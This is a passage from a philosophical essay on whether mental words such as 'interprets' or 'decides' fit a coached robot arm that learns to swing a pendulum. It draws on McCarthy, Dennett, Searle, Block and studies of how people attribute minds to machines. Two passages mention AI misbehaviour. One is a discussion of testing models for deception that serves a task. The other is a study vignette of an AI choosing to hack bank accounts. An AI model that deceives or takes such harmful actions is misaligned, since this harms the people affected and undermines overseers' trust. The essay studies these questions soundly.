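An experiment could separate the two explanations more directly. An engineer could save the coached reward function from the grid version each time it changed, then train a standard learner on the same sequence of rewards. If this learner did about as well, the rewards would account for the gain. If it did much worse, the trainer's ability to respond to this particular arm's progress would matter, but that would show only the value of well-timed information.

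The third step has a deeper problem. Evidence supports a hypothesis H only to the extent that it is more likely if H is true than if H is false:

odds of H after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | H) / P(evidence | not H)

Here H is the claim that the robot's relations make it a subject. Someone who accepts H and someone who rejects it agree about every line of the program, so they should make the same prediction about how well the robot will swing a pendulum. If both give success a probability of 0.9 (an invented figure), the ratio of the two probabilities is 1, and a success leaves the odds of H unchanged. No performance result can settle their disagreement, because they disagree only about what to call the mechanism.

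Grüneberg and Suzuki also seem to count failure as evidence for their concept. When one trainer's coaching didn't work, they took this as a sign that the robot reflects different strategies. If both good and poor learning confirm that the robot is subjective, no result of the experiment could have counted against that claim.

They might reply that building something tests a concept even if its performance doesn't. Floridi's philosophy gives design this kind of role, and they leave the full defence of that approach to his work. The reply is partly right, because an engineer can't implement a hopelessly vague idea, so a working robot shows that at least part of the relational concept is clear enough to build. But it doesn't show that the concept captures subjectivity, just as the success of Kobori and Suzuki's earlier learner, which gave each state a "temperature", wouldn't show that any of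 the states were warm.

### Agency relative to a frame

Grüneberg and Suzuki could defend their view more radically by saying that whether a system is an agent always depends on how it is described. Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue for a view of this kind in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025). They start from four common requirements for an agent: it must have a boundary, be the source of its actions, have a goal, and adapt what it does to pursue that goal. They then argue that checking any of these requires first making a choice that the system itself doesn't determine. Together these choices form a "reference frame". Abel and colleagues present the argument as philosophical and leave a formal proof for later work.

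Goals are perhaps the clearest case. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees can be described as having the goal of doing so, and a rock as having the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A reward function that gives zero for everything is compatible with any behaviour, because no behaviour could earn more. Excluding such goals requires a further principle about which goals are meaningful.

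The choice of boundary affects premise 3. Engineers often treat reward as something that reaches a learner from outside. On this view, the coached reward function is part of the robot's surroundings, and revising it changes those surroundings. If the boundary is drawn to include the reward function, the same revision is something the robot does to itself. The program is identical in both cases, so the robot's relation to itself depends on where someone draws the boundary, unless there is a reason to prefer one boundary to the other.

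Whether a finished policy adapts also depends on the definition. It chooses different actions in different states, which is adaptation if any change of output counts. But it always makes the same choice in the same state, so by a stricter standard it is a fixed rule.

Theories of agency differ on whether even the thermostat, the simplest of the four cases, is an agent. *Discovering Agents* (2022) looks for systems that would behave differently if their actions had different effects. An installed thermostat doesn't qualify, because it wouldn't change if someone altered the heater. The thermostat together with its design process does, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. For the same reason, the process of training a reinforcement learner counts as an agent, but the finished policy generally doesn't. By this test, both the standard learner and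 the coached robot are plausible agents while they are learning. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) excludes the thermostat because it only compares the temperature with its set point and doesn't assess whether anything is significant.

Kagan and colleagues object that Abel and Barreto's group makes agency a property of the observer's perspective, and so no longer an objective feature of a system. But a property can be relative to a frame and still be objective. A passenger walking forward on a train travelling at 100 kilometres an hour might be moving at 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the ground. Both speeds are objective, and anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one into the other. The objection is stronger for agency than for speed, because nobody has a comparable rule for converting a verdict on agency from one frame to another.

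Abel and Barreto's group calls the choice of frame arbitrary but leaves open how to choose one. It suggests that a good frame might be one that helps to predict or explain what a system does. If so, "arbitrary" is too strong, because people can have good reasons for choosing a frame even if the system itself does not dictate one. Floridi defends "pluralism without relativism" on similar grounds. Levels can be better or worse depending on how well they cohere with other levels, how fully they use the available data, and how well they serve explanation and prediction. For example, a list of vintages and prices is useful for ordering wine but not for judging its taste.

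People may also choose a description because it serves their interests. In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) regard agency as a status that emerges from social interactions and can vary with the observer and the legal setting. They note that calling AI models agents can shift blame from companies and developers to the models. For example, saying that the Tsukuba arm "misinterpreted" a slow trainer makes the mistake sound like the robot's, while saying that the program matched the signal to the wrong half-second suggests that the engineers should have set a longer time window.

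Frame-dependence therefore gives Grüneberg and Suzuki only a modest defence. They can stipulate a level at which "interprets" means assigning a signal to a movement and checking it against earlier signals. At that level, the grid version does interpret feedback, and so does the improved spam filter. But they can't then rely on anything else people normally expect from someone who interprets, because that level contains no observables for checking it.

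## When mental words are justified for a machine

Premise 5 is that mental words properly apply to whatever acts subjectively. The four-level mapping doesn't establish this, but there may be more general grounds for using mental words about machines. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several, and none starts from a system's relations to itself and a trainer.

### Beliefs for a thermostat

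The computer scientist John McCarthy took the most generous view in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He considered a mental description legitimate when it expresses the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict, repair or improve the machine.

His simplest example is a thermostat. He gives it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and the goal that the room should be OK. It has no beliefs about its own beliefs. It doesn't need to understand the concept of cold, because the words "too cold" belong to the language of the person describing it. He admits that nobody needs this description to understand a thermostat, and that he defends it partly to be provocative.

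The descriptions become more useful in larger systems. When the upstairs of his house was too hot, McCarthy wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. In fact, the downstairs controller had tried to shut off the hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck. Each explanation pointed to a different part to check.

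An engineer could talk the same way about the Tsukuba arm that kept spinning its pendulum. "It believes that hard swings earn approval" suggests looking at the reward function, while "it is trying to stop at the top but can't" suggests looking at the motor. Such descriptions can help even an engineer who has the whole program, because the program alone doesn't show what the robot has learned.

McCarthy argues that the beliefs we ascribe to a machine should be fairly consistent, change sensibly when new information arrives, and explain the machine's behaviour as a way of pursuing its goals. If two sets of beliefs explain the same behaviour, he prefers the smaller one, so he would ascribe none to a stone.

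He also ascribes mental qualities one at a time instead of assuming that they come together as a mind. This counts against premise 5. If each quality needs its own evidence, showing that the coached robot is a subject wouldn't show that it considers or interprets anything.

### Patterns that other descriptions miss

In *True Believers*, Daniel Dennett (1981) argues that a system really has beliefs if a method he calls the intentional stance reliably predicts a large amount of its behaviour. Someone using this method treats the system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will do what those beliefs and desires make reasonable.

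An obvious objection is that the method works for everything. If we assume that a lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, we correctly predict that it will stay where it is. Dennett answers that everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose its beliefs to fit. With a chess computer, however, assuming that it wants to avoid losing its rook lets an observer rule out many legal moves that they couldn't otherwise have ruled out.

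If Dennett is right, the fact that engineers fully understand the coached robot doesn't rule out mental words for it. His argument addresses another worry, that beliefs might exist only for observers who can't follow the mechanism. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone. They would still miss something if they didn't see that the broker could have placed the same order with quite different movements, and that the market would have reacted the same way.

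Dennett's account raises a different problem for the robot. He points out that a thermostat's mechanism could just as well control the water level in a tank, so its "belief" is hardly about temperature. If someone gave the thermostat a way to see shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying fuel, each addition would leave fewer other uses that it could fit. Its states would then be about heat in a richer sense.

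The coached robot is close to the simple thermostat in this respect. Its reward function covers two numbers, a pendulum's angle and speed. An engineer could connect the program to a toy boat instead, so that the numbers were the boat's heading and turning speed, and a light sensor could send the feedback signals in place of the trainer. However well the program learned, nothing in it would register that the pendulum and the trainer were gone. Saying that it "interprets the trainer's feedback" therefore implies a connection to the trainer that the program barely has.

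*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, proposes a further test, the "unity condition". A mental explanation is justified when it covers a range of behaviour that no single mechanical explanation covers. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many different sensations, and a physiologist may find nothing common to all these cases except that the animal wants food. A thermostat closes its switch by the same mechanism every time. The coached robot also handles every "good" by one rule, so calling this "interpreting" doesn't group together any behaviour that the rule doesn't already cover.

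### Calculating whether a goal explains more

In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Laurent Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They compare the hypothesis that a system is a device, which follows some rule from inputs to outputs, with the hypothesis that it is an agent, which pursues some goal. By Bayes' rule, observing the system's behaviour multiplies the odds that it is an agent rather than a device by P(behaviour | agent) / P(behaviour | device).

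In an invented example, a toy robot can move in four directions on a floor marked with squares. Someone places it on five different squares and notes its first move from each.

- If it is a device, there is a 50 per cent chance that it makes the same move everywhere, and a 50 per cent chance that it has a separate fixed move for each square. All moves are equally likely.
- If it is an agent, it wants to reach one of four charging points, each equally likely, and makes the best first move 90 per cent of the time.

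Suppose the robot makes a variety of moves, and each is the best first move towards the same charging point. Leaving out the tiny chance that it had another goal and kept making mistakes, the probabilities are

P(behaviour | agent) = ¼ × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.148

P(behaviour | device) = ½ × (¼)⁵ ≈ 0.0005

The goal explains the moves about 300 times better. Now suppose the robot moves east every time and one charging point is due east of all five squares. The agent explanation still gives 0.148, but the device explanation now gives about 0.125, because "always move east" is a simple rule. The ratio falls to 1.2, so the goal explains hardly anything extra, as with the lectern.

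The answer depends on which rules count as possible devices. If the comparison included the toy robot's own program, that program would predict all the robot's moves, and no goal could predict them better. Orseau and colleagues call their definition of agency relative for this kind of reason. Dennett could add that a goal may still describe something real, because robots with many different programs could share it.

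The same kind of comparison can test a word such as "interprets". A pupil who works out what a trainer means would probably notice after a while that the trainer always reacts 1.2 seconds late, but a robot with a fixed time window never would. Describing the robot as interpreting feedback therefore predicts different behavior after a hundred late signals than describing it as applying a fixed window, and the published algorithm supports the second description.

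Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, apply the intentional stance to a machine's internal workings. Their model stores beliefs as probabilities and desires as preferences about what the agent will observe, then uses both to choose a plan. Their example is a T-shaped maze where the agent can go left, go right or visit a cue, and may find cheese or get a shock.

If the agent believes the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, it has a reason to visit the cue first. If the cue then indicates left, the agent goes left. An agent with the same belief but a preference for shocks would go right. Because the belief and the preference are separate quantities, an engineer can change one without the other and see what the agent does.

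Wilson and colleagues attribute any unexpected behaviour by such an agent to its beliefs, preferences or model of the world, never to its way of deciding. This is true of agents built to their design. For other systems, the assumption makes mental descriptions too easy to defend, because one can usually find strange beliefs and preferences that fit the behaviour. Investigators need to measure these independently before using them to explain it.

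### Same behaviour, different workings

Some philosophers think that neither a machine's behaviour nor its program can settle whether it has mental states. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines sitting in a room with sheets of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and English rules for matching one set of symbols with another. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules and returns answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand Chinese. He concludes that a computer running the same program wouldn't understand Chinese either, because it would have nothing that he lacks.

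Searle holds the same view when the program is connected to a robot. Some of the symbols might come from a camera and others might move the robot's legs, but the man in the room wouldn't know this. Someone with enough time could likewise calculate the Tsukuba arm's reward function on paper and send back the joint commands, without learning that there was a pendulum or that one of the numbers meant praise.

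Searle also replies to McCarthy's thermostat example. He thinks that saying a thermostat "perceives" a change is a metaphor, which comes naturally because tools serve human purposes. He then says, explicitly without argument, that any theory on which thermostats have beliefs must be false. His more helpful remark is that real beliefs can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, rational or superstitious, and that nothing about a thermostat corresponds to these differences.

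In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), McCarthy answers that the man and the process he carries out are different things, like Mr Hyde and Dr Jekyll sharing a body. The man may not understand Chinese, but the process might, if it meets certain other conditions for understanding. This is a fair objection to inferring from the man's ignorance of Chinese that the program doesn't understand it either. But it doesn't establish whether a given program meets those conditions, and the coached robot's program treats a "good" only as a number to match with recent movements.

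Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that two systems could behave identically in every actual or possible situation yet differ in intelligence because of how they process information. This claim is narrower than saying that machines can't think.

One of Block's examples is Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that imitated a psychiatrist. It ranked certain words, and "My father is afraid of everybody" would produce a stock reply about fathers because "father" ranked above "everybody". Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to ELIZA in private. Block thinks whether a machine is intelligent shouldn't depend on how easily people are fooled.

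Longer conversations revealed that ELIZA was a program, so he also imagines a machine that could pass as human in them. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation of a certain length, and it replies by looking up the next line. With 1,000 possible remarks at each turn, ten turns would allow 10³⁰ conversations, so nobody could build it. But if it existed, the intelligence in its answers would be that of its programmers.

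Not every difference in workings matters, though. Block also describes Martians who trade with humans, write for human journals and enjoy human films. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work very differently from human ones. Block says it would be chauvinism to conclude from this that the Martians aren't intelligent.

For the coached robot, one need not choose between Dennett and Block. A second arm might learn how quickly each trainer reacts. If every trainer at Tsukuba reacted within the usual window, the two arms could behave identically throughout the experiment, but inspecting their programs would reveal that only the second could adapt to a slow trainer. Dennett can count this as a difference in behaviour under other conditions, and Block as a difference in processing. Both therefore have a reason to use "interprets" more readily for the second arm.

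### Names that mislead their authors

Programmers choose the names of their programs' parts. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned of "wishful mnemonics", such as calling a program's main loop UNDERSTAND. He suggested calling it something like G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood.

This is easy to try on the grid version of the coached robot, with three of its steps labeled G1, G2 and G3. G1 takes the states recorded between 0.3 and 0.8 seconds ago, G2 fits curves to them, and G3 keeps the smallest value from several curves. Someone who read only this description would probably guess that G1 corrects for a delay and that G3 is cautious about unusual data, but would be unlikely to guess that the three steps consider and interpret something.

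McDermott's test can show that people credited a machine with an ability because of a name, but it doesn't show that the machine lacks the ability. A list of what each neuron does while someone reads a novel wouldn't look like understanding, even though the person understands the novel.

Henry Shevlin and Marta Halina argued in 2019 that AI researchers should apply rich psychological terms with care. One such term is "theory of mind", which usually means the ability to work out what others think and want. People use this ability in teaching, teasing, lying and much else. If researchers say a machine has a theory of mind because it passed one test, readers may expect it to be capable of these other things too.

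These arguments suggest four questions to ask about any mental word.

1. Does it help to predict something that the usual description of the mechanism doesn't?
2. Would a plainer word do as well?
3. Does it lead people to expect abilities that the machine lacks?
4. Does it name a state or process that plays the matching causal role?

A word doesn't have to do well on all four. Calling a computer's storage "memory" adds little predictive power, but few people now take the word to mean that a computer recalls its past as a person does.

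### Six words for the coached robot

| Word | Plainer wording | What it may wrongly suggest | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives | None needed | Nothing | Literally true |
| Compares | Takes the smallest of several values | Very little | True of the grid version, but not of the published continuous version |
| Considers | Selects the states in a time window | That it weighs alternatives | Misleading |
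| Interprets | Matches and filters signals | That it looks for the trainer's meaning | Acceptable only with a definition |
| Reflects | Changes with the training | That it thinks about the training | True of effects, false of thought |
| Decides | Selects or calculates | That it has grounds for refusing | Acceptable for movements, misleading for feedback |

"Receives" and "compares" are accurate, but they don't support premise 5 because they aren't especially mental. A radio receives signals, and a thermostat compares the temperature with its set point.

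Saying that the robot "considers" which movement a signal is about leads to wrong predictions. A robot that did so might take longer over an unclear signal, or choose a different movement when the obvious one made no sense. The program always looks back by the same amount and has no state that corresponds to a possibility it entertained and then rejected.

"Interprets" already has a technical use. Computer scientists call a program that runs another program step by step an "interpreter", without implying that it thinks about what the programmer meant. Using "interprets" to mean only that the robot assigns and filters signals would be just as unproblematic, but Grüneberg and Suzuki list the word among the robot's mental abilities.

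Training shapes the arm's behaviour, but to reflect on anything, the robot would need something like what McCarthy calls introspection, which is forming beliefs about one's own mental state. His simple example is a program that checks whether it has a piece of information and asks for it if it doesn't. The coached robot doesn't do even this, since it never detects that it has too few signals about some part of the swing and can't ask for more.

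Whether "decides" is justified depends on what the robot is supposed to be deciding. McCarthy defines a free action relative to a theory about a machine's beliefs. The action was free if changing the belief "I should do X now" to "I shouldn't do X now" would have prevented it. Something similar holds for the arm's movements, because changing what the robot has learned about pushing left can change whether it pushes left.

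The grid version's equation contains no such state to change for feedback. The program takes the smallest value, and the new reward follows. An engineer could add a switch that accepts or ignores each signal, and reversing the switch would reverse the outcome. But a thermostat also has a state that could be reversed this way, so passing McCarthy's test wouldn't mean that the robot decided for itself.

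If the coached robot counts as subjective in Grüneberg and Suzuki's sense, then "considers" is a counterexample to premise 5, because that mental word doesn't properly apply to the robot. Grüneberg and Suzuki could restrict the premise to words that fit the algorithm, but then the algorithm would justify the words and the robot's subjectivity would add nothing to the justification.

### Intention without planning

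In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that the standard model-free learner can intend a result without planning for it. Such a learner has no model for predicting the results of its actions. Once trained, it looks up an action for each state. Ashton and Franklin compare this with fast, intuitive human thinking, and point out that people do many things intentionally without deliberating.

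Ashton and Franklin support this with a definition from legal philosophy. Someone acts intending a result if they want it, believe the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The definition doesn't mention planning, and Ashton and Franklin think a learner's reward function can plausibly supply the wanting.

The belief is harder to find. A model-free learner stores how well an action has turned out, not what the action leads to. It might assign a value of 5 to a leftward push because the push usually raises the pendulum, but the value would be the same if the push had earned the same reward in some other way.

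Psychologists test for this difference in animals by teaching a rat to press a lever for food, then making the food unpleasant by pairing it with illness, away from the lever. Some rats press less at the next opportunity, which suggests they press because of what they expect to get. After long training, rats may go on pressing out of habit. A model-free learner resembles these habitual rats, since it needs new experience before its values change. The grid version of the coached robot can likewise repeat a movement for a while after the coached reward for it has faded.

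Ashton and Franklin could reply that human habits are often intentional too. But on the account of habit they draw on, by the philosopher Markus Schlosser, a habit is intentional only if the person consciously formed a relevant intention at some point. For example, a driver may change gear without thinking, but at some point intended to learn how. A model-free learner has never formed such an intention, so the comparison with people supports only the weaker claim that its behaviour is directed towards a result.

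Even the word "agent" implies less than it seems to, since engineers can apply it to a finished table that lists one action per state. "Controller" would often be just as informative and would leave open whether the machine has intentions.

### Beliefs and desires in language agents

The case for mental words is stronger for programs built around language models. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) that, according to most leading theories, these programs have beliefs and desires. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues described in 2023. Each resident was a program that recorded its observations, goals and plans as sentences, and a language model used those sentences to choose the resident's next action.

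One resident started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met and invited all the others, asked what they would like to do there, and used their answers in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that the resident's beliefs and desires are the sentences in its records, as long as those sentences have the right effects. On one common theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The resident seems to meet this condition for the party.

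"It wants to hold a party" also does well on the four questions. It predicts further invitations. It unites a long list of conversations that would otherwise have little in common, as Bennett's condition requires. The plainer statement that a file contains a certain sentence doesn't predict what the program will do with that sentence. An experimenter could check the causal role by replacing the party with a book club and seeing whether the conversations changed. The main risk is that "wants" may wrongly suggest that the resident would be disappointed if nobody came.

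Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that, on some of the theories that support attributing beliefs to language agents, a simple reinforcement learner also has beliefs if it responds to changes in ways that promote its goals. They note that followers of Dennett can exclude a thermometer, because treating it as a believer doesn't explain it any better than treating it as an instrument. They also discuss Eric Schwitzgebel's view that believing something partly consists in being disposed to have certain experiences. On this view, a language agent without experience could be at most a borderline believer.

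### Restraint, and what it can miss

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, review research on how people attribute human qualities to AI and urge more restraint in doing so. They find no strong evidence that language models have the intentionality people often attribute to them. They prefer to say that a system's output contains an answer, rather than that the system knows it. They also report a proposal to replace the term "reasoning traces", used for the text a model produces on the way to an answer, with "intermediate computations".

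One of their reasons is that words can affect trust. In a study they describe, participants who attributed more knowledge, memory and reasoning to ChatGPT were more likely to take its advice. The study doesn't show that the attributions caused this, because people may attribute more intelligence to a system after finding its advice good.

Freire and colleagues accept mental words as shorthand if the writer makes their scope clear and doesn't confuse a similar function with the same underlying ability. This is sensible, but the plainest wording can leave out something true. In one experiment they cite, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered that representation, the model's moves changed. A reader told that the model represents the board could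 have predicted this result, while a reader told only that its output contains legal moves could not.

Word choice also matters when developers decide whether to release a model. Suppose safety tests show that a new model gives more false answers than the previous one. The developer may be more willing to release it if the testers report "errors" than if they report "deception", which is a stronger word. Ashton and Franklin describe deception, in the ordinary sense, as representing something false as true, knowing that it is false, and intending the other person to believe it.

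A tester can look for evidence of the second and third parts without settling whether a model has experiences. The model might answer correctly in one setting and falsely in another where the falsehood helps it finish a task. It might stop giving the false answer once it no longer helps, or when the model has information that the listener already knows the truth. An ordinary error probably wouldn't follow this pattern. If a model's answers do, "false output" is too weak a description, because a developer relying on it would have no reason to expect the next falsehood where it would be most useful to the model.

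## What people see in a robot that learns

People rarely check whether a word for a mental state is justified before they use it. A trainer who watches the Tsukuba arm swing its pendulum higher after each "good" may say that the arm has understood, without having seen its program. Whether people ascribe a mind to a machine is a separate question from whether it has one. A research plan in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) addresses only what people ascribe, and notes that misplaced trust and emotional dependency arise from what people perceive, whether or not an AI has mental states.

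In 2014, Gruneberg and Suzuki used a questionnaire to study how people perceived the coached robot's behaviour. They took the results to support their relational account and to imply that subjective intelligence "cannot be externally observed". Three months after the article appeared, they published a one-page notice, *Corrections to "An Approach to Subjective Computing"* (2014), which is worth checking before relying on the article.

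The two conclusions are compatible if subjectivity consists in how a system's internal states are related, because someone who sees only a moving arm can't see those relations. But a critic who thinks the robot isn't a subject would also expect observers to find no subjectivity in it, so their failure to find any isn't evidence for either view over the other.

The 2014 conclusion also makes the 2012 argument harder to defend. In the 2012 paper, Grüneberg and Suzuki treat the robot's improved behaviour as confirmation of their concept, but anyone can observe that improvement by timing the pendulum. Things we can't observe often have effects we can, as a virus causes a fever, but the extra reward from coaching already explains the arm's improvement. The case for the robot's subjectivity therefore has to rest on its program.

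"Cannot" may be too strong, though, because people can also test the robot. A trainer who repeatedly reacted late on purpose could discover the fixed time window without reading the program.

### Watching a machine learn

*Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025) studied what people infer about a learning program just by watching it. In the first study, nine people thought aloud while watching a program learn to cross a grid of ice with holes in it. The researchers asked them what was going on in "the brain of the agent". Of the 264 statements collected, 50 were about how the program made decisions, 36 about what it knew, 23 about its goals and 18 about how it learned. One participant inferred that the program wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward function didn't encode safety.

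The word "brain" and the human-like figure on the ice may have encouraged such answers, so the second study used two simulated service robots. One cleaned a room while avoiding vases, and the other was an arm that pushed a box of medication across a table. The arm used an actor-critic learner, like the continuous version of the coached robot. Thirty-four people recruited online watched clips of each robot from early, middle and late in its training. After each clip they answered questions about the robot's goals, knowledge, decisions and learning, which gave 816 answers.

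Viewers were good at judging progress. Their ratings rose as the robots improved, and they correctly saw that the cleaning robot was ahead at first and the arm later. By the last clips, they had almost stopped remarking that a robot lacked knowledge.

Participants' explanations were less reliable. "It learns through trial and error" was right, but one participant thought the cleaning robot had divided the room into quadrants, and another thought it was calculating a path to the dirt. The robot learned by filling in a table with a number for each move in each situation, and it chose moves by looking up those numbers. No entry represented a quarter of the room, and the robot did not plan a route. The arm's program stored what it had learned in a quite different form, but participants gave the same four kinds of explanation for it.

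Much of the participants' vocabulary came from the questions. Asking "What goals do you think the robot has?" invites people to name a goal, and the instructions had already told them what each robot was supposed to achieve. Some resisted, and one wrote, "I don't think the robot is making decisions". The second study therefore shows how people use these words when prompted, but not how often they would choose them unprompted. Participants explicitly mentioned machine-learning mechanisms in only eight cases, even though they had just read an introduction to reinforcement learning.

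According to *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026), people by default attribute mental capacities to machines as a shortcut for explaining what the machines do, especially under high cognitive load. Coaching may well encourage this shortcut, since the trainer has to judge a fast-moving pendulum and signal within about a second.

### Faces, senses and stories

*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) describes an early survey that separated agency, the capacity to plan and act, from experience, the capacity to sense and feel. Respondents placed a social robot's agency between that of a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child, but its experience roughly level with a dead person's. People therefore seem to separate acting from feeling, as Grüneberg and Suzuki do, though this doesn't show that they would call the robot a subject.

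A robot's face can change how people talk to it. *Attribution of autonomy and its role in robotic language acquisition* (Förster and Althoefer, 2021) analyses recordings of people teaching the names of shapes to a child-sized humanoid called Deechee. The researchers had asked them to imagine that the robot was two years old. In two experiments with ten participants each, the program randomly gave every object a positive, neutral or negative value. The robot smiled and reached for positive objects, and frowned at and rejected negative ones. In an earlier experiment, used for comparison, nine people had taught the robot without these displays.

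Participants made an average of 3.34 and 2.73 remarks per minute crediting the expressive robot with emotions, wants or autonomy, compared with 0.57 in the earlier experiment, where the robot had no emotional displays. Most of these remarks contained "like" or "want". With the displays, individual totals ranged from 3 to 158. Without them, seven of the nine participants made no such remarks and one made 43 of the 54. Emotional displays therefore seem to prompt most people to talk this way, while a few do so without them.

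People who make such remarks don't always believe them. A parent can tell a child that her doll is hungry without believing it, and these participants had been told to treat the robot as a toddler. But the habit can be hard to suppress. One man had decided to give the robot only names and corrections, yet when it seemed undecided about an object, he asked whether it wanted it. The apparent indecision may have come from a fault in the robot's vision program, which sometimes detected one object as two. If the two had opposite values, the robot switched rapidly between reaching and rejecting.

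People seem to look for senses in a robot when judging whether it can have opinions. *Factors influencing subjective opinion attribution to conversational robots* (2025) reports a survey of 389 people in Japan. Each watched a seven-second clip of either a lifelike android or a small, mechanical-looking robot, and read that it was either autonomous or remotely controlled by a person. They then rated how well the robot could understand 90 things, such as the enjoyment of food, and how far it had each of the five senses.

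In all four groups, people who credited the robot with more sensory ability also credited it with more understanding of such things. This doesn't show that adding a sensor would make people credit it with more understanding, because everyone in a group saw the same clip. The differences within each group came from the observers, and someone inclined to believe a robot can smell may also be inclined to believe it has opinions. The survey also measured opinions indirectly, through what people thought the robot could understand.

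The paper cites research in which a robot's remarks about food became more credible when it mimicked eating. Mimicking a bite doesn't give a robot taste, so a cue can make a robot more credible even when it lacks the ability the cue suggests. None of these cues corresponds to the robot's relation to its own evaluation model, where Grüneberg and Suzuki locate its subjectivity.

People's beliefs about robot minds can change without any cue from a robot. In an experiment in *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), people rated whether robots could have a conscious mind at 6.36 on average after a video supporting the idea and 3.02 after one opposing it. According to *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), even imagining people treating a robot kindly leads people to attribute more mind to it.

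This limits what we can learn about a machine from people's ascriptions. If a thermometer responded to stories about the weather as well as to the temperature, we would need another instrument to know when to trust it. Hilpert and colleagues could check people's ratings of learning progress against the rewards the robots earned, but there is no agreed measure of subjectivity against which to check people's impressions of it.

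### Who people hold responsible

What people attribute to a machine can have practical consequences even when it is poor evidence about the machine. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people to read about an AI system that hacks into bank accounts and to rate, from 0 to 100, how much the system and its user had caused the losses. In one experiment, three groups of just over 50 people each read a different version of the story.

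| Who chose what | User's causal rating | AI's causal rating |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the hacking | 82.0 | 62.2 |
| The user asked for money; the AI chose hacking | 50.9 | 79.5 |
| The AI chose both | 48.0 | 78.1 |

Carro and Lagnado suggest that the AI's autonomy explains the shift. But the first two versions also differ in whether the user wanted a crime, and that alone could lower the user's rating. The AI chooses the harmful method in both the second and third versions, but it has a goal of its own only in the third. Philosophers often treat having one's own goals as central to autonomy, yet the ratings hardly change between these two versions.

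Another experiment reversed the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a person did the hacking. Participants gave a person who followed an order to hack a causal rating above 80, compared with about 62 for an AI that did the same. When the hacker had chosen the method, the ratings were above 90 for a person and about 80 for an AI. Participants evidently didn't treat an AI as equivalent to a person, even in the same role.

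Describing the AI as two components instead of one also seems to have made the user look less important. In a further experiment, a language model planned the hacking and a separate tool carried it out. The user still asked only for money, but the user's causal rating was 25, about half what it had been when the story described a single system. The two ratings came from groups recruited for different studies, so some of the gap may reflect who took part.

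These results bear on the worry that calling machines agents lets companies avoid blame. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had ignored or skipped security tests, participants rated the developer as a major cause. Their ratings of the user fell, and their ratings of the AI stayed much the same. So people can see an AI as a major cause and still hold its maker responsible, at least when they are told what the maker did wrong, which doesn't always happen with real incidents.

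The participants read stories that told them what the AI had decided, so the ratings measure reactions to a description. The ratings are therefore relevant to Grüneberg and Suzuki's wording. If people hear that a robot "decides by itself" what to do with feedback, they may hold the robot more responsible for a bad result and its trainer less, even though the description refers only to a fixed rule for processing signals.

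### When a mistaken ascription helps

Falsely ascribing feelings to a machine may still help it learn. Deechee's program picked out words its teachers stressed and linked them to what the robot was sensing and to the value of the object in front of it. When a teacher said "you don't *like* it" to a frowning robot, the program could link "like" to a negative value. The word often entered the vocabulary the robot used in later sessions.

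Förster and Althoefer compare this with how adults talk to small children. When a toddler pushes a toy away, a parent might say, "No, you don't want that." Some developmental psychologists think children learn their first words for refusing and wanting from such remarks. The parallel recalls Fichte's idea that adults summon a child to free activity before the child can fully understand. With the robot, however, the benefit came from a program designed to pick up stressed words, and Förster and Althoefer did not test whether the remarks made the robot learn faster or use words better.

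The teachers were partly right. A negative value made the robot reject an object, so teachers who said "you don't like it" correctly predicted what the robot would do. They went too far only if they meant that the robot felt dislike or had a reason for it, since the program had assigned the values at random.

The same habit can interfere with training. While one participant was showing Deechee a crescent, it kept producing the words "circle" and "no". The "no" happened to come when it sounded like a contradiction, and he told the robot not to argue with him. A trainer who believes the Tsukuba arm considers what each signal means might save praise for the end of a good swing. The program would apply that praise only to whatever the pendulum had done in the previous half-second or so.

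An experiment could test whether describing the arm in mental terms helps people train it. The engineers could tell half the trainers that the arm interprets their feedback, and the other half that it applies each signal to movements made 0.3 to 0.8 seconds earlier. They could then compare how well the arms learned and how accurately the trainers predicted the next swing. If the first group did better, "interprets" would be a useful word for the instruction manual, but it could still misdescribe the arm, just as sailors can navigate by imagining that the stars are fixed to a sphere around the Earth.
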